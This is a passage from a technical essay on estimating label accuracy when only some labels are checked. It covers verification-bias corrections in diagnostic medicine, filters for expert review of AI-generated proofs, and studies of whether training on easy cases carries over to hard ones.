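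The extrapolation has a standard error of about 3.8 points even if the trend is exactly straight. If we assume nothing about the trend's shape, the most able checker's results are compatible with any accuracy from 52% to 72%, depending on the 80 cases that checker left unsettled. An owner who tries this should therefore pay for at least one checker who can settle nearly every case.

The method also requires that the choice of checker affects only whether a case gets settled. If the least able checker settles some cases wrongly, the 80% figure partly measures that checker's mistakes. Cases must also be assigned to checkers at random. A manager who gives the hardest cases to the best checker would produce a downward trend even if the weak labels were equally accurate on settled and unsettled cases.

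Many methods of this type also assume that a checker who settles more cases would settle every case that a less able checker would. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider this assumption particularly unlikely to hold for randomly assigned decision-makers. A chemist, for example, may settle cases that a mathematician with a better overall record cannot. Arnold and colleagues don't need this assumption, but they need enough decision-makers with high release rates to extrapolate reliably.

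Selective labels can be a problem even when there are no hidden factors. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection often fail even then. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there is no overlap, meaning there are no labeled cases of that kind to weight. They propose adding labels inferred from decisions on which experts consistently agree, which works if the experts agree because they are right. This is less useful for checking, because checkers who always give up on a certain kind of case provide little evidence about its true label, whereas a judge who always jails a certain kind of defendant is in effect predicting a crime.

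### Varying the assumed gap

If the owner has no random assignment to exploit, sensitivity analysis can still show how much the conclusion depends on the unchecked cases. Let $\delta$ be the weak labels' accuracy on checked hard cases minus their accuracy on unchecked ones, in percentage points. Since the 2,950 unchecked hard cases make up 29.5% of the pool, the estimate is

$$90.5 - 0.295\,\delta.$$

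Suppose the owner will train on the weak labels only if at least 85% of them are right.

| Assumed gap (points) | Accuracy on unchecked hard cases | Estimate for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 87.6% |
| 18.6 | 61.4% | 85.0% |
| 20.3 (true value) | 59.7% | 84.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 81.7% |

The decision flips at a gap of 18.6 points. Sampling error makes the decision more fragile, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval falls to 85% at a gap of only about 7 points. The 6,050 unchecked easy cases could have a gap too, and a gap of 5 points among them would lower the estimate by another 3 points.

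Rambachan and colleagues develop this approach for predictive algorithms. The analyst chooses upper and lower limits for how much the chance of an outcome can differ between unselected and selected cases with the same recorded features. Their method converts those limits into bounds on the algorithm's accuracy, error rates or other performance measures. They applied it to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, which sees defaults only on the loans it makes. A benchmark credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. Rambachan and colleagues report the "breakdown" level of hidden selection at which this difference would disappear, and leave readers to judge whether that much is plausible.

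Other sensitivity analyses assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors affected which cases were selected. In the example, the limit might be that a hard case with a correct weak label was at most twice as likely to be checked as one with a wrong label (the true ratio is 2.7). Rambachan and colleagues find such limits difficult to reason about when selection reflects other people's past decisions, sometimes several in a row, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant then decides whether to accept it.

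Judging what is plausible is the weak point of any version. The owner might reason that hidden difficulty is unlikely to matter more than recorded difficulty, which lowers the weak labels' accuracy from 95% to 80% among checked cases. Assuming a hidden gap of the same 15 points gives an estimate of 86.1%, so the owner would wrongly go ahead. The 80% figure is too high because of the hidden selection, which makes recorded difficulty look less important than it is.

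Past pools can provide better evidence about the gap. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues adjust for changing error rates, and their adjustment can be added to importance weighting or prediction-powered inference. They suggest testing it by treating each past pool in turn as if its true labels were unknown, building an interval from the other pools, and checking whether it overlaps the interval based on the true labels. They acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage for every pool if the bias can vary arbitrarily. Past pools help the owner only if someone eventually determined the true labels of their difficult cases, because otherwise they have the same gap as the present data.

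Some choices don't depend on the missing labels. If two relabeling rules give the same labels to every unchecked hard case, the owner can compare the rules without knowing whether those labels are right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves a much less obvious result of this kind. It studies the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness, which here means making positive decisions at similar rates for both. If labels are missing at random and overlap holds, the data determine the best achievable trade-offs exactly. Without restrictions on who gets selected, the data only narrow them to a range. But if the data still show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm can't be among the best, one can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair,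 whatever the missing labels are.

### Recording difficulty with a model's help

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends either what-if analyses like the one above or finding more data about why values are missing. Here, the second option could mean asking a strong model to rate how difficult each case is. If the ratings separated tractable cases from stubborn ones, difficulty would become a recorded feature, and weighting on it would give 84.5% again. The standard error would be about 3.3 points, since only 5 of the trusted labels are for stubborn cases.

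Imperfect ratings help much less than one might expect. Suppose the model correctly categorizes a certain share of each kind of hard case and makes random mistakes on the rest.

| Share of hard cases rated correctly | Weighted estimate for the pool |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 90.5% |
| 80% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 86.9% |
| 100% | 84.5% |

Using a model's difficulty ratings removes only about a sixth of the bias if the ratings are right 80% of the time. Checkers settled nine easy cases for every hard one, so 9 of every 13 checked cases that the model rates as hard are actually easy.

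The model's mistakes in rating difficulty probably wouldn't be random either. A question with a tempting wrong answer may look easy to the strong model and also mislead the weak labeler, and the ratings would then miss the cases that matter most. If the ratings are useful, the owner should find that weak labels on checked cases are less accurate where the model predicts difficulty, and that checkers settle fewer of those cases. But passing this test doesn't show that the ratings capture all of the hidden difficulty. Whether any model's difficulty estimates are good enough for this is an open question, and answering it would require trusted labels for some of the cases that checkers first gave up on.

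## Partial verification in diagnostic medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with selectively checked labels since at least the 1970s. They evaluate a cheap test by comparing it with a *reference test*, such as a biopsy, that settles whether a patient has the disease. The cheap test supplies the weak label $W$ and the reference test supplies the trusted label $Y$. Because biopsies are invasive and expensive, most patients who test positive get one, but most who test negative don't. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) traces the names for the resulting error to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who wrote about "work-up bias" in 1978, and to Begg and Greenes, who called it *verification bias* in 1983 and published a way to correct it.

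The error affects both sensitivity, here the share of diseased patients who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test, and doctors verify 90% of the positive results but only 5% of the negative ones.

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Verified with the reference test | 180 | 40 |
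| Diseased, among the verified | 90 | 2 |
| Healthy, among the verified | 90 | 38 |
| Diseased, estimated for all | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy, estimated for all | 100 | 760 |

Among verified patients, the test was positive for 90 of 92 diseased people (98% sensitivity) and negative for only 38 of 128 healthy people (30% specificity). Both figures are badly wrong because hardly any of the people who tested negative were verified.

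Begg and Greenes start from the rates that selection has not distorted. Half of the verified positives are diseased, so about 100 of all 200 positives should be. Among verified negatives the rate is 2 in 40, which makes 40 of the 800. The corrected sensitivity is then 100/140, or 71%, and the corrected specificity is 760/860, or 88%. As a formula,

$$P(W=1 \mid Y=1) = \frac{P(W=1)\,P(Y=1 \mid W=1, S=1)}{\sum_{w} P(W=w)\,P(Y=1 \mid W=w, S=1)}.$$

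With a single yes-or-no test, this gives the same answer as importance weighting. Each verified positive counts for 200/180, or about 1.1, patients, and each verified negative counts for 20 patients.

The correction assumes that labels are missing at random, which here means that doctors chose whom to verify based only on the test result, or on the result and chance. The *predictive values* are the share of positive results that are right (50% in the example) and the share of negative results that are right (95%). Under this assumption, they need no correction, just as the relabeling rule needed none when the team chose its trusted cases by the filter's flags. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that they do need correction if doctors also used other information about the patient.

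### Few verified false negatives

A *false negative* is a diseased patient with a negative test. The corrected sensitivity depends almost entirely on the example's two verified false negatives. It would be 100% with none, 83% with one, and 56% with four. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 2 in 40 runs from 0.6% to 17%, so the data are compatible with any sensitivity from about 42% to 95%.

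Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found published results that a single case could have changed substantially. A 2004 study of a self-sampling test for cervical cancer had 435 participants, of whom 122 got the reference examination. None of the verified women with a negative test had the disease, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. If one of them had, it would have been 70%. A large study of heart scans had a much more stable corrected sensitivity because it had 32 false negatives. Its estimate was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

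The best-known case is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Punglia and colleagues (2003) had PSA results for 6,691 men, of whom 705 had a biopsy. For men under 60, they reported a corrected AUC of 0.86, meaning that a man with cancer would have a higher PSA level than a man without it 86% of the time. But no biopsy had found cancer in a man under 60 with a PSA level below 0.9, although roughly 2,300 of the men were in that range. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding one such cancer would have reduced the AUC to about 0.78.

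There were probably many such cancers. Cronin and Vickers estimate that well over 100 of the low-PSA men in Punglia's study had cancer, based on data from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which offered biopsies regardless of PSA level.

They also ran a simulation designed to satisfy the missing-at-random assumption. It had 5,000 patients, 10% of them diseased, and a test with a true AUC of 0.75. The chance of verification rose with the test result, from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of patients to 34% in the highest, and averaged 10%. Five rounds of verification on the same patients gave corrected AUCs of 0.55, 0.69, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions the average was 0.76, so the correction had little bias. But 95% of the estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as wide a range as in a fully verified study of 100 patients.

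Cronin and Vickers computed nominal 95% confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which resamples the observed patients many times to see how much the estimate varies. These intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Resampling cannot produce a false negative if the study found none.

Verifying more patients helped only if some of them had low test results. When 60% of patients were verified, but almost nobody with a result in the lowest third, the estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. When 10% were verified, spread more evenly over the test results, the estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

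### One biopsy that stood for 220 men

The PROSTAGRAM study compared three ways of screening for prostate cancer: magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and PSA. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the 403 men who had results for all three. PROSTAGRAM recommended a biopsy to anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 166 men who had a biopsy, 16 had clinically significant cancer. Day and colleagues applied the Begg-Greenes correction separately to each of the eight possible combinations of results.

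| Test | Sensitivity, raw | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, raw | Specificity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 87.5% | 87.9% | 50.7% | 78.9% |
| Ultrasound | 56.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% | 78.0% |
| PSA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 80.7% | 91.6% |

Specificity rose a lot, as expected, but sensitivity hardly moved. This may be because the correction relied on a single biopsy among the men who were negative on all three tests, though Day and colleagues attribute it to having recruited ordinary men with no particular sign of cancer. Of those 221 men, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged a spot on his scan, and it found no significant cancer. The correction treats him as typical of the other 220 and so assumes that none of them had it either. If his biopsy had been positive, the same method would have added 220 cancers, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7%.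 The published 95% interval, 69% to 100%, comes from bootstrapping and can't reflect this possibility.

The ranking of the tests is more reliable than the sensitivities themselves. All three sensitivities have the same denominator, the total number of men with cancer, so any cancers that every test missed would lower them all by the same factor. Among the men who had biopsies, MRI detected 14 cancers and PSA detected 6. That ratio doesn't depend on the 220, though with only 16 cancers it is still imprecise.

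### Resampling the verified patients

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, correct the bias by building new datasets. They estimate each verified patient's chance of having been verified, then draw from these patients with replacement, with probability inversely proportional to that chance. In the example, a verified patient with a negative test would be 18 times as likely to be picked in each draw as one with a positive test. They calculate sensitivity and specificity with the usual formulas in each of 1,000 such samples and average the results. Researchers can run any standard analysis on the resampled data without deriving a special correction for it.

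The estimates had little bias in most simulations, but they were noisier than those of existing methods, partly because each sample was only as large as the verified group. A follow-up paper, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), draws samples as large as the whole study. A second version also balances the numbers of diseased and healthy patients. With 200 patients, 10% of them diseased, a true sensitivity of 60% and a true specificity of 90%, the standard error of the sensitivity was 21 percentage points for the 2022 method, 18 for the larger samples and 15 for the balanced ones. The standard error for the older Begg-Greenes formula was 14 points, so the resampling methods are more convenient than older methods but not more precise.

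Correction was also easier in these simulations than it would be in most screening programs. Patients with a negative test had a 40% chance of verification, and Arifin and Yusof discarded any simulated dataset in which one of the four combinations of test result and disease was empty. This excludes studies with no verified false negatives, which Cronin and Vickers warn about. Discarding those datasets probably also explains why every correction underestimated sensitivity, at 84% or less against a true value of 90%, when there were 200 patients and 10% were diseased. Even the analysis with complete data averaged under 88%.

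On real data, the 2025 methods agreed with the older ones. Of 650 patients given a liver scan, 344 were verified, and the corrections lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 90% to 84%. For diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast, only 88 of 900 patients were verified, and the estimated sensitivity fell from 79% to 29%. The 2025 methods gave an interval of 18% to 55% for the corrected sensitivity, while the Begg-Greenes interval was 13% to 45%.

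### Decisions based on unrecorded symptoms

A doctor who orders a biopsy despite a negative test usually has a reason, such as a lump that feels wrong. If the reason isn't in the data, the patients whose negative results were verified are more likely to have the disease than those whose results weren't, and the correction overestimates how many of the unverified patients have it.

This may have happened in a study of fine-needle aspiration, in which a doctor draws cells from a breast tumor through a thin needle. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022) used records of 1,820 tumors from a French cancer hospital. The reference test was *histology*, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Many patients without histology had follow-up imaging over 18 months instead. When the researchers counted both as verification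 and left out unclear needle results, the needle test's sensitivity was 97%. When they counted only histology and applied the Begg-Greenes correction, it fell to 86%. Filling in the missing results with a statistical model that also used age, tumor size and an imaging risk score gave 87%.

The uncorrected figure could well be closer to the truth. Of the tumors with a negative needle test, 139 had histology, which found cancer in 24 (17%). The correction applies that rate to the other 632. But the hospital had followed up 472 of those and found one cancer, whereas a 17% rate implies about 81. Follow-up imaging is less accurate than histology, but it would have to miss nearly every cancer for the correction to be right. It is more likely that doctors ordered histology when a physical examination or a scan looked worrying. The statistical model included the imaging score, but the physical examination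 findings were not available.

(The unclear needle results mattered about as much as verification did. There were 154 of them, and counting them all as mistakes would lower the sensitivity from 97% to 85% without any other correction.)

Alonzo gives a more extreme example, from a 2005 study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. All 487 patients had come to an emergency room with chest pain. Doctors ordered the reference test, an X-ray of the arteries, for 50 of the 80 patients with a positive result and 28 of the 407 with a negative one. The correction lowers sensitivity from 74% to 24%. Of the 28 verified patients with a negative result, 15 had the disease, and the correction applies that rate, more than half, to the 379 unverified ones, although the 28 were probably not typical.

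Several extensions drop the missing-at-random assumption, and Alonzo reviews them. In Zhou's method from 1993, the analyst supplies a ratio: how much likelier doctors were to verify a diseased patient than a healthy one with the same test result. For the 1,000 patients above, if the ratio is 1 for positive results, different ratios for negative results give:

| Diseased patients' chance of verification, relative to healthy ones | Diseased among the 800 negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
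|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 76 | 57% | 88% |
| The same (Begg-Greenes) | 40 | 71% | 88% |
| Twice as high | 21 | 83% | 89% |
| Five times as high | 8 | 92% | 89% |

The data fit every row equally well. Specificity barely changes, because healthy patients make up nearly all the negatives whatever the ratio is. Alonzo notes that the ratio is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

Kosinski and Barnhart (2003) instead work out every combination of sensitivity and specificity that the missing results could produce. For the echocardiography study, sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. Although this range is wide, the raw figures from the verified patients, 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity, cannot both be right, because a sensitivity of 74% would require a specificity of at least 91%.

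Other methods use extra diagnostic tests or patient characteristics to include disease status in a model of verification, or put a prior distribution on Zhou's ratio. Analysts can then test whether disease status affects verification, but the result is only as reliable as the model, as with the tests that Molenberghs and colleagues criticized.

### Experts who see only what a filter passes

AI systems can now produce candidate proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. One solution is to have another model filter the candidates, so that experts read only the ones that pass. Passing the filter is then like a positive test, and expert review is like a biopsy. If the 1,000 patients were 1,000 candidate proofs, experts would know of 92 valid proofs, 2 of which the filter had rejected, when it had actually rejected about 40 of 140. If experts never read a rejected proof, the filter's sensitivity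 would appear to be 100%, and the Begg-Greenes formula could not correct that estimate because no rejected proof would have a trusted label.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a filter for this situation. They want it to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%. If a share $p$ of the candidates is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they find is

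$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}{p \times \text{sensitivity}}.$$

If 1 in 100 candidates is valid and the filter keeps 95% of the valid ones, raising its specificity from 36% to 58% means it keeps 45 candidates for every valid one among them, down from 68.

The method separates looking for errors from confirming them. One model splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each part. A second model checks each possible error 16 times, and the filter rejects the solution if enough of the 16 checks on any one error find it fatal. The comparison method asks a model to judge the whole solution 16 times and counts the votes.

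Nie and colleagues tested this on three sets of mathematics problems with gpt-oss-120b, which they chose because it is fairly weak. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, specificity rose from 38% to 70% on Putnam competition problems, from 69% to 85% on the Hard2Verify set, and from 36% to 58% on research problems. On average, experts would have 46% fewer invalid solutions to read, or 57% fewer after the model that confirms errors was trained further.

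The researchers could enforce the 5% limit because they already knew which solutions were valid. They set the filter's threshold on the same solutions they tested it on, and the limit meant at most two wrong rejections on the Putnam problems and one on each of the other sets. In a more realistic check, they chose the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. The filter then rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. This is a good result, but with only 50 valid solutions, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as 14%.

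A threshold chosen this way carries over only if the known valid solutions resemble the ones the filter will check later. The valid solutions in the Putnam test were official ones, while the invalid ones came from language models, so the filter may have benefited from differences in style. A model's correct proof could be longer or stranger than an official solution, and the filter could be more likely to flag it as invalid by mistake. Hard2Verify doesn't have this problem, because models wrote all of its solutions.

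The filter has also been useful in research. Using a stronger model, it found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined, and experts confirmed the mistakes. Combined with a problem-solving system, it helped prove three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a major area of number theory. But these successes don't show how many valid proofs the filter rejected during the search. Medicine has a partial safeguard against missed cases, because a patient with a missed cancer is likely to become ill and return, whereas a wrongly rejected proof goes unnoticed unless somebody rereads it, for example in a random check of rejected cases.

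Comparing two filters is easier than measuring what share of valid proofs one filter keeps. A laboratory can run both filters on the same candidates, have experts review everything that either one passes, and count the valid proofs each passed to see which keeps more. As with MRI and PSA, valid proofs that both filters reject don't affect the ratio of the two counts.

### Outputs with no reference test

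Medicine is a poor comparison for cases that experts can't settle at all. Doctors skip biopsies mainly because of the cost and the risk, and a biopsy would give an answer for most of the patients they skip. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial showed that researchers can get the missing answers by offering everyone a biopsy. For a long program or a proof that relies on unfamiliar theory, experts may have no equivalent test.

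Medicine also has the problem of imperfect reference labels, though in a milder form. Begg and McNeil (1988), in *Assessment of Radiologic Tests*, listed the lack of a definitive reference test as a source of bias, separate from incomplete verification. Day and colleagues treat biopsy as accurate but note that the PROSTAGRAM study did not repeat any biopsies to check. In mathematics, Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, which experts with doctoral-level training had annotated step by step, and changed 5 of its 42 "valid" solutions to invalid. One of the five cited a theorem that doesn't exist. Under the original labels, a filter that correctly rejected all five would have appeared to wrongly reject at least 12% of the valid solutions.

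Unsettled cases also limit how much a random check can show about a filter's sensitivity. Suppose experts draw 50 of the 800 rejected proofs at random, settle 40 of them and find 2 valid. If the 10 they can't settle are all invalid, 4% of the rejected proofs are valid and the filter's sensitivity is 76%. If all 10 are valid, the share is 24% and the sensitivity is 34%. Drawing more rejected proofs would not narrow that range much if the experts still couldn't settle a fifth of them.

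## What "easy" means, and whether training on easy cases carries over to hard ones

In the running example, the hard cases were hard in two ways at once: checkers settled few of them, and the weak labels on them were often wrong. These two things don't have to go together. "Easy" has at least four meanings that matter here:

- **Easy for people to answer:** someone with the right schooling can produce a correct answer without much effort.
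- **Easy for people to verify:** someone shown an answer can tell whether it is right. This largely decides which cases get trusted labels.
- **Easy for the weak labeler:** its labels on such cases are usually right.
- **Easy for the strong model:** the model that will learn from the labels already gets such cases right.

A machine-checked proof of a famous open problem is extremely hard to find but easy to verify, because a program confirms every step and people only need to check that the formal statement matches the problem. Many people could write a plausible policy memo in an afternoon, but finding out whether its recommendation works may take years, and experts may still disagree. A trusted subset made up of whatever people can verify might therefore contain very difficult proofs and no policy memos.

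People and models also struggle with different questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. A third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Judging by the answers of thousands of language models, it is in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A college-level question about how to classify a new enzyme is in the easiest tenth of its dataset.

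### Which meaning matters for which correction

As the running example showed, an error rate measured on the trusted subset is biased only if the checked cases are easier or harder than average for the weak labeler. Other kinds of difficulty can matter more for other corrections.

| Correction | Difficulty that matters most |
|---|---|
| Error rate | For people verifying and for the weak labeler, because the bias depends on how the two are related |
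| Noise matrix | The same two, within each true class |
| Importance weights | For people verifying, because the weights depend on who got checked |
| Filter or relabeling model | Also for the model that does the filtering or relabeling |
| Learned example weights | For the model in training, because its gradients set the weights |
| Training on clean easy labels alone | For the strong model |

The last row describes an alternative to correcting the pool. The owner could train a strong model on only the 950 clean labels for easy cases and hope that it also does well on the hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) presents this as a hope for when labels on the target task are poor, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

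### Early results with clean easy labels

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared a model trained on easy questions, the same model trained on hard questions, and the model without any training on the task. They tested all three on hard questions and calculated the *supervision gap recovered*:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

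Hase and colleagues mostly defined difficulty by human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. In their main experiments, they gave Llama-2 70B eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In others, they used 160 examples to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, or to finetune a small set of added parameters. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, where 100% means that easy training data worked as well as hard data.

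Some of these estimates are very imprecise. When school grade separated easy from hard science questions, SGR was 96%, give or take 10 points. It was 97%, give or take 59 points, for high-school versus college questions, and 72%, give or take 93 points, for trivia. In some cases, there was also little accuracy to recover. On the grade-school science questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 86% to 92%.

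The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. On college science and mathematics questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Easy data can still be the better choice if hard labels are less reliable. On the college questions, Hase and colleagues found that easy data with 10% of its labels wrong was preferable to hard data with 20% wrong. In the running example, 40% of the weak labels on hard cases are wrong, so the clean easy cases would probably be the better choice there too.

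Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. To check whether the examples merely taught the answer format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. These generally did worse than the best real examples, so format alone doesn't explain the results. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data.

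Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, proposed that models that judge answers carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than models that write answers. They used competition mathematics problems with five official difficulty levels and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained a *reward model*, which scores solutions, on easy problems only, and used its scores to weight a vote among many sampled solutions. The weighted vote beat an unweighted one, by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones. In programming, they trained a 34-billion-parameter model and its reward model on introductory problems. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 programs, instead of taking the first, raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

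They also used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning on problems of all levels. On 500 test problems, two 7-billion-parameter models, finetuned on different sets of worked solutions, improved as follows:

| | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 67 | 32 |
| First model, after | 108 | 39 |
| Second model, before | 105 | 39 |
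| Second model, after | 128 | 42 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that the second model solved 34% of the problems overall, compared with 33% for an earlier model trained on all levels. But 23 of the 26 additional problems it solved were easy. With a different training algorithm, adding the hard problems to the training lowered the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. The reward model was therefore much more useful for choosing among solutions than for teaching the model to solve hard problems.

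Sun and colleagues attribute the reward model's success to evaluation being easier than generation. This explanation is plausible in mathematics, where a judge can go through a solution step by step, but much weaker for policy memos.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaced coarse levels with a continuous difficulty score for every problem in six datasets. The scores came from people's results for contest mathematics, competitive programming and chess puzzles, and from the results of thousands of language models for the other three datasets. Ding and colleagues then finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on contest mathematics and grade-school word problems, using one of seven difficulty bands at a time. The model generally improved most on test problems about as difficult as those it was trained on, and training on the harder bands did much worse than training on a mixture. A small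 chess model's gains extended further beyond the difficulty it was trained on.

To check the model-based scores, Ding's team asked people which of two problems was harder. The scores agreed with people better than GPT-4 Turbo's own rankings did, so an owner who wants to record hidden difficulty may do better to pool many models' results than to ask one strong model to rate each case. However, Kordi and colleagues point out that Ding's team had selected the models whose rankings best matched people's, so some of the agreement comes from that selection.

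### Gains near the training difficulty

Kordi and colleagues went further by defining difficulty entirely by what models get wrong. They used *item response theory*, which educational testers use to score students and questions together. In its simplest form, the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is two units lower has a 12% chance. Fitting the formula requires knowing which answers were right, so an owner can't use it to rate cases without trusted labels.

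The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins by difficulty, using the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset from a public leaderboard. The datasets covered school science, grade-school and competition mathematics, professional knowledge, reasoning puzzles and long stories such as murder mysteries. The researchers then finetuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and measured the change in accuracy on the other nine bins compared with the original model.

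Refitting the difficulty scores with only a quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same order. Newer Qwen models, which were not used to fit the scores, also did worse on the harder bins.

Accuracy improved mostly in bins close to the training bin, and in distant bins it sometimes fell below the original model's. For example, after training on the easiest bin of professional-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 14B improved on nearby easy bins, but the gain shrank quickly from the middle of the range onward. Training on the hardest bins of reasoning puzzles made the same model worse at easy ones. Accuracy on school science changed very little in any bin. On grade-school mathematics, the effect of training carried over to other bins moderately well for the Qwen models but mostly didn't for the Llama models.

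Any single result here could be noise. The stories dataset has only about 76 questions per bin, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because the models didn't learn consistently from bins of fewer than 55 examples. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurs across datasets and models.

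Some of the losses may have come from the finetuning itself. On competition mathematics, training on the dataset's own answers or solutions made every model significantly worse, so the researchers replaced them where possible with correct solutions sampled from one Qwen and one Llama model. The short official answers in the other datasets may also have made models worse, which would look like poor transfer regardless of difficulty.

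Human measures of difficulty correlated weakly with the scores, mostly below 0.3 in absolute value. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with model difficulty in grade-school mathematics, but at −0.08 in competition mathematics. The competition result is less surprising given that the leaderboard uses only the hardest official level of those problems, which leaves less variation to explain. A wrong official answer can also make an easy question look hard for models. Kordi and colleagues checked for this and found five such questions in the hardest bin of grade-school mathematics, under 4% of the bin.

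### Results from 2026

Several newer experiments changed the difficulty of the training cases and got very different results.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found that the difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered in *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model's probabilities show which words to make more or less likely at each step. They compared training on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it never solved, and 25,000 drawn at random. The students reached nearly the same accuracy with all three sets. Training on grade-school problems and on extremely difficult ones also gave final scores within two points of each other, though both generally did worse than training on a more varied set.

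This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that clean labels on easy cases are enough. The teacher gives guidance at every step, even on problems it can't solve, whereas the owner of the pool has no such guidance for hard cases.

A translation model learned more from hard examples than from easy ones. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) trained it to use the terms that a glossary prescribes. They called an example hard if the model's previous version, translating without the glossary, missed at least one of those terms. With 76,000 glossary examples in every run, the model used the right term 78.7% of the time when all the examples were easy and 89.9% when all were hard. Making a quarter of them hard produced 71% of that improvement.

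Liao and Melero's explanation is that a model can get an easy example right without reading the glossary, so it never has to learn to consult it. A person with the glossary might find easy and hard examples equally simple. The easy examples resemble the easy cases in the earlier logistic model, where the technical check was always zero, so training on them could not teach the model to use it.

Reinforcement learning on easy problems can improve a model's performance on harder ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) used artificial word problems whose difficulty could be set exactly. Training Llama 3.2 1B with reinforcement learning on problems with one to five reasoning steps raised its accuracy from 16% to 87% on six-step problems, and from 3% to 27% on problems with eleven or more steps. Supervised finetuning on worked solutions was less reliable, and on two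 of the three kinds of problem it could make a model worse at hard problems. Presenting the easy problems first made no consistent difference with either method.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar split. Training on small planning problems improved models' performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised finetuning. But transfer to the same procedure in a different representation was close to zero or negative. A model can therefore transfer better from easy cases to hard ones of the same form than between equally difficult cases of different forms.

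Difficulty matters in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 20% of the time produces a mixture of right and wrong answers 83% of the time, compared with only 8% for a problem that it solves 1% of the time. This may be why *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that small models did as well with only the easier problems as with the full set. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the hardest examples worked best with GRPO, which could also happen if the model sometimes solved them.

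### Why the results disagree

| Study | What makes a case hard | Training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
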